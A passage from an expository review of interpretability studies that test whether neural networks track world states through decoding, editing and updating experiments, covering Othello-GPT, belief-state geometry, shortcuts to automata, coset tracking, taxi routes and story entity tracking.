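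| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The results from the untrained network show that the nonlinear decoder could not compute the board state by itself. But an error rate of 1.7% per tile means about one wrong tile per board on average, so the decoder often fails to recover the complete state.

The linear decoders did badly because they were trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Working out a disc's colour from this also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear function cannot combine the two facts in the way needed. Linear decoders succeeded when trained to predict which player owns each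 disc, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same result even for a one-layer network. If the state includes whose turn it is, the two descriptions of the board are isomorphic, like the two descriptions of an orbit, and only the restriction to linear decoders favours one of them.

For the editing test, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations at the latest move until the decoder reported a different state for one tile. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong predictions from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 positions from legal play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 across 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. The second result is more impressive because the network could not have learned those positions from its training data.

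The edits worked best when they covered five layers. In one example, after an edit to a single layer, the next layer restored the original disc. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain that information about the real board comes in from earlier positions, which the edit doesn't change. We would expect this if the activation at the latest position is only part of the network's state.

The Othello network thus passes the decoding test with some errors, and the editing test for the next move. The experiment did not continue games from an edited board, so it did not show whether the network would keep track of the altered disc in later moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports some evidence about updating in ordinary games: a linear decoder can also identify which discs are changing colour at each move.

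Later studies found that the network also relies on many brittle heuristics. One might work only for a single line of tiles, and only in certain positions. Relying on such heuristics doesn't rule out a match, since neither isomorphism nor bisimulation restricts how a system computes its next state. But the match will fail in any position the heuristics don't cover, and these gaps are most likely in positions unlike those in the training games.

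Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They linked the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision, and the features were very similar across models. This strengthens the evidence that the board can be decoded from a model's internal state, but doesn't address whether that state updates as the board does.

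### The geometry of belief states

In Othello, the moves determine the board. When part of the world is hidden, a good predictor needs a belief state instead. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on symbols from small random processes whose true belief states they could calculate.

One process has three hidden states, so a belief consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that can occur form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final activation to the three probabilities reproduced this fractal. The researchers checked the map on data not used to fit it. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle,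 so the fractal did not come from the fitting method.

A second process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and then repeats. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a good predictor must remember it because the third bit depends on both. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can be in 36 different belief states.

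The transformer represents such cases differently. Distances between its internal representations matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than the distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore makes distinctions that matter only for later readings, as bisimulation requires. The researchers found the whole geometry only when they combined the activations from all layers. The top layer's activations aren't used at later positions, so they don't have to preserve distinctions that don't affect the next bit.

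Shai and colleagues say that they did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updates, and they did not edit beliefs. The fractal in the top layer cannot be what the network updates, so the update must use activations in lower layers. Good prediction also does not require a linear code, since a transformer with hand-set weights predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

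Follow-up studies also found belief states in recurrent networks, and found separate beliefs about independent processes. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extend this to agents that influence each other in a loop, a case that Boyd and colleagues' theory of modular models had left open. They prove that an observer's beliefs about the agents stay independent if they start out independent and the observer sees everything the agents send each other. The observer can then keep a separate belief about each agent.

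Transformers trained on such sequences learned the smaller representation. In one experiment, up to five agents passed messages round a circle. For five agents, a joint belief can vary in 59,048 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 40. The researchers counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. With three or more agents, the count was within one of the number that separate beliefs would need to reach 95%. For five agents, a joint belief would have needed 124 dimensions to reach that threshold.

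With two agents, linear decoders recovered the belief about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the part of the activation that encodes the belief about one agent with the same part from another sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the correct prediction for the new belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. Some processes resisted such edits. The main measurements concern the next symbol, so they don't show whether the network later updates an inserted belief correctly.

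### Shortcuts

A transformer that updates a state one move at a time needs at least one layer per move, because each update depends on the one before. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) explain in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* how transformers with few layers can still track a state over long sequences. They define a shortcut as a solution in which the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

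One shortcut combines moves before applying them to any state. Each move is a table that gives the next place for every starting place, and the tables for two moves can be combined into one table for both. Suppose the robot in the corridor goes left once and then right three times. The network can combine the first two moves and the last two at the same time, and then combine the results.

| Moves | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
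|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Right, right | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Four moves take two rounds, eight take three, and a thousand take ten. The intermediate results are tables for stretches of the sequence, and the robot's position appears only at the end. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that such a shortcut exists for every finite deterministic system.

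For a corridor of any length, two layers are enough. The network can find the last time the robot was at either end and add up the moves since then, because no wall can have blocked any of them. For some other systems, such as one that tracks every rearrangement of five objects, no fixed number of layers is enough for input sequences of every length unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

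In the experiments, ordinary training found shortcuts for many systems. The shortcuts were brittle and worked poorly on sequences longer than those in training. Transformers could learn to proceed step by step instead by writing down intermediate states.

A network that uses a shortcut can pass the decoding test perfectly, and therefore the updating test too, as long as nobody alters its internal state. But if researchers change only the decoded place, the next prediction may change while later ones don't, because the network computes later places from its tables of moves.

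Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for shortcuts in language models they trained to follow rearrangements of a set of objects. If a model worked step by step, the number of moves for which a decoder could read the correct arrangement would grow by a fixed amount with each layer. If it combined stretches of moves in pairs, that number would double with each layer. They also altered the first move, then restored the original activations for part of the sequence at a chosen layer, to see which positions still affected the answer.

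The models showed no evidence of step-by-step tracking. Some combined stretches of moves in pairs. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the arrangements, and then combined stretches in pairs to choose among the rest. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, and the second was often less reliable on long sequences. These results go beyond decoding because the restored activations changed the answers, but they mostly reveal a set of tables for stretches of moves in the network.

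### Tracking a merged state

Some transformers never learn to track the full state. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained networks to track four objects through a series of moves, using only the 12 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. These rearrangements fall into three classes of four, and the order of the moves doesn't affect which class the result belongs to. From the 17th move to the 100th, one transformer named the right class 99.96% of the time and the right arrangement 24.98% of the time. It had learned to track the class, which is a quotient of the full state, and was guessing among the four arrangements in each class.

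Even after five million training updates, a transformer trained on the 24 possible rearrangements of four objects failed to track the exact arrangement after nine moves. It did track whether the number of swaps was even or odd.

Recurrent networks showed a different kind of merging during training. An even number of swaps can put five objects into 60 arrangements. At one stage, the networks tracked only the positions of two objects, which groups the arrangements into 20 classes of three. This grouping is a sufficient equivalence, because the two objects' current positions and the next move determine their next positions.

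But it doesn't suit a network that combines stretches in pairs. Suppose the network records, for each stretch, only where that stretch would move the two objects from their original places. An earlier stretch may have moved them elsewhere, and the record for the later stretch doesn't cover those places. Zhang and Li prove that summaries of stretches can be combined only if their classes form a quotient group, which is a stricter condition than sufficiency. In their survey, standard transformers learned only classes of this stricter kind. One transformer with added feedback between positions learned the other kind, so the contrast observed in training is not a law.

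Zhang and Li also tested updating in six recurrent networks at this stage by copying a small part of the internal state, between three and seven dimensions, from one run into another. The second run then continued with its own remaining moves. Over the next 50 moves, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions followed the class from the first run, updated by the moves of the second. When they copied everything except this small part, at least 89.1% of predictions stayed with the original class.

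In four of the networks, the average internal states for the 20 classes lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. For each move, a single rotation took every class's average approximately to the average for the class that the move led to. The averages therefore approximately satisfied the commuting square for a homomorphism. Individual internal states varied around these averages and followed the rotations less closely.

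These networks pass all three tests for the merged state. They do not yet match the full world, because the merged state combines arrangements that require different answers. Their accuracy on the exact arrangement is therefore only about one in three. All six networks later came close to tracking the arrangement exactly, although one then lost the ability.

### Streets, stories and larger models

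The transformer trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan gives the most detailed evidence about transitions in a larger world. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the internal signal for an intersection, gave the network a move and measured which intersection's signal grew most. They averaged the rest of the internal state over other rides, so the network had less information than usual. The correct next intersection's signal grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. In ordinary rides, a decoder trained for each move identified the next intersection in 89.2% of cases when tested at intersections it had not seen in training.

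For the editing test, the researchers moved the taxi's encoded position from one intersection next to the goal to another. In 93% of 200 scenes, the network then chose the move that would reach the goal from the new position. It chose that move in none of the scenes without the edit, and in 8% when the researchers used the signals of random intersections instead.

This network also seems to carry its position forward. Erasing its record of past positions made the current one harder to decode, while erasing the past moves did not. But a decoder in layer 18 finds the right intersection in rides of more than 18 moves. A chain with one update per layer would not reach back to the start of such a ride, so the network can't be taking one step at a time throughout. It passes all three tests approximately, but still represents the wrong position on some unusual routes.

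All these networks are much smaller than the leading language models of 2026, and the researchers knew the true states of the networks' worlds. Ehrlich and colleagues think the next step towards studying pretrained language models is to find a network's beliefs without knowing them in advance.

Stories can test whether a model tracks its environment, because following a story requires keeping track of where people and things are. Earlier work had found that models trained only on text failed completely at tracking objects in boxes, even with 175 billion parameters. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports behavioural evidence that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities in natural narratives, and that models can do it better than people. The paper notes that finding pairwise combination inside transformers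 shows that they have the machinery for tracking, but not that they use it to understand language.

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) examines the internal representations of language models as they process stories. With little training data, its decoders recover the story's changing state with good accuracy. However, the decoders include rules for how one state can follow another, and the study warns that researchers must account for these built-in assumptions. If the decoder already contains the update rule f, a decoded state that changes correctly may reflect the decoder more than the language model.
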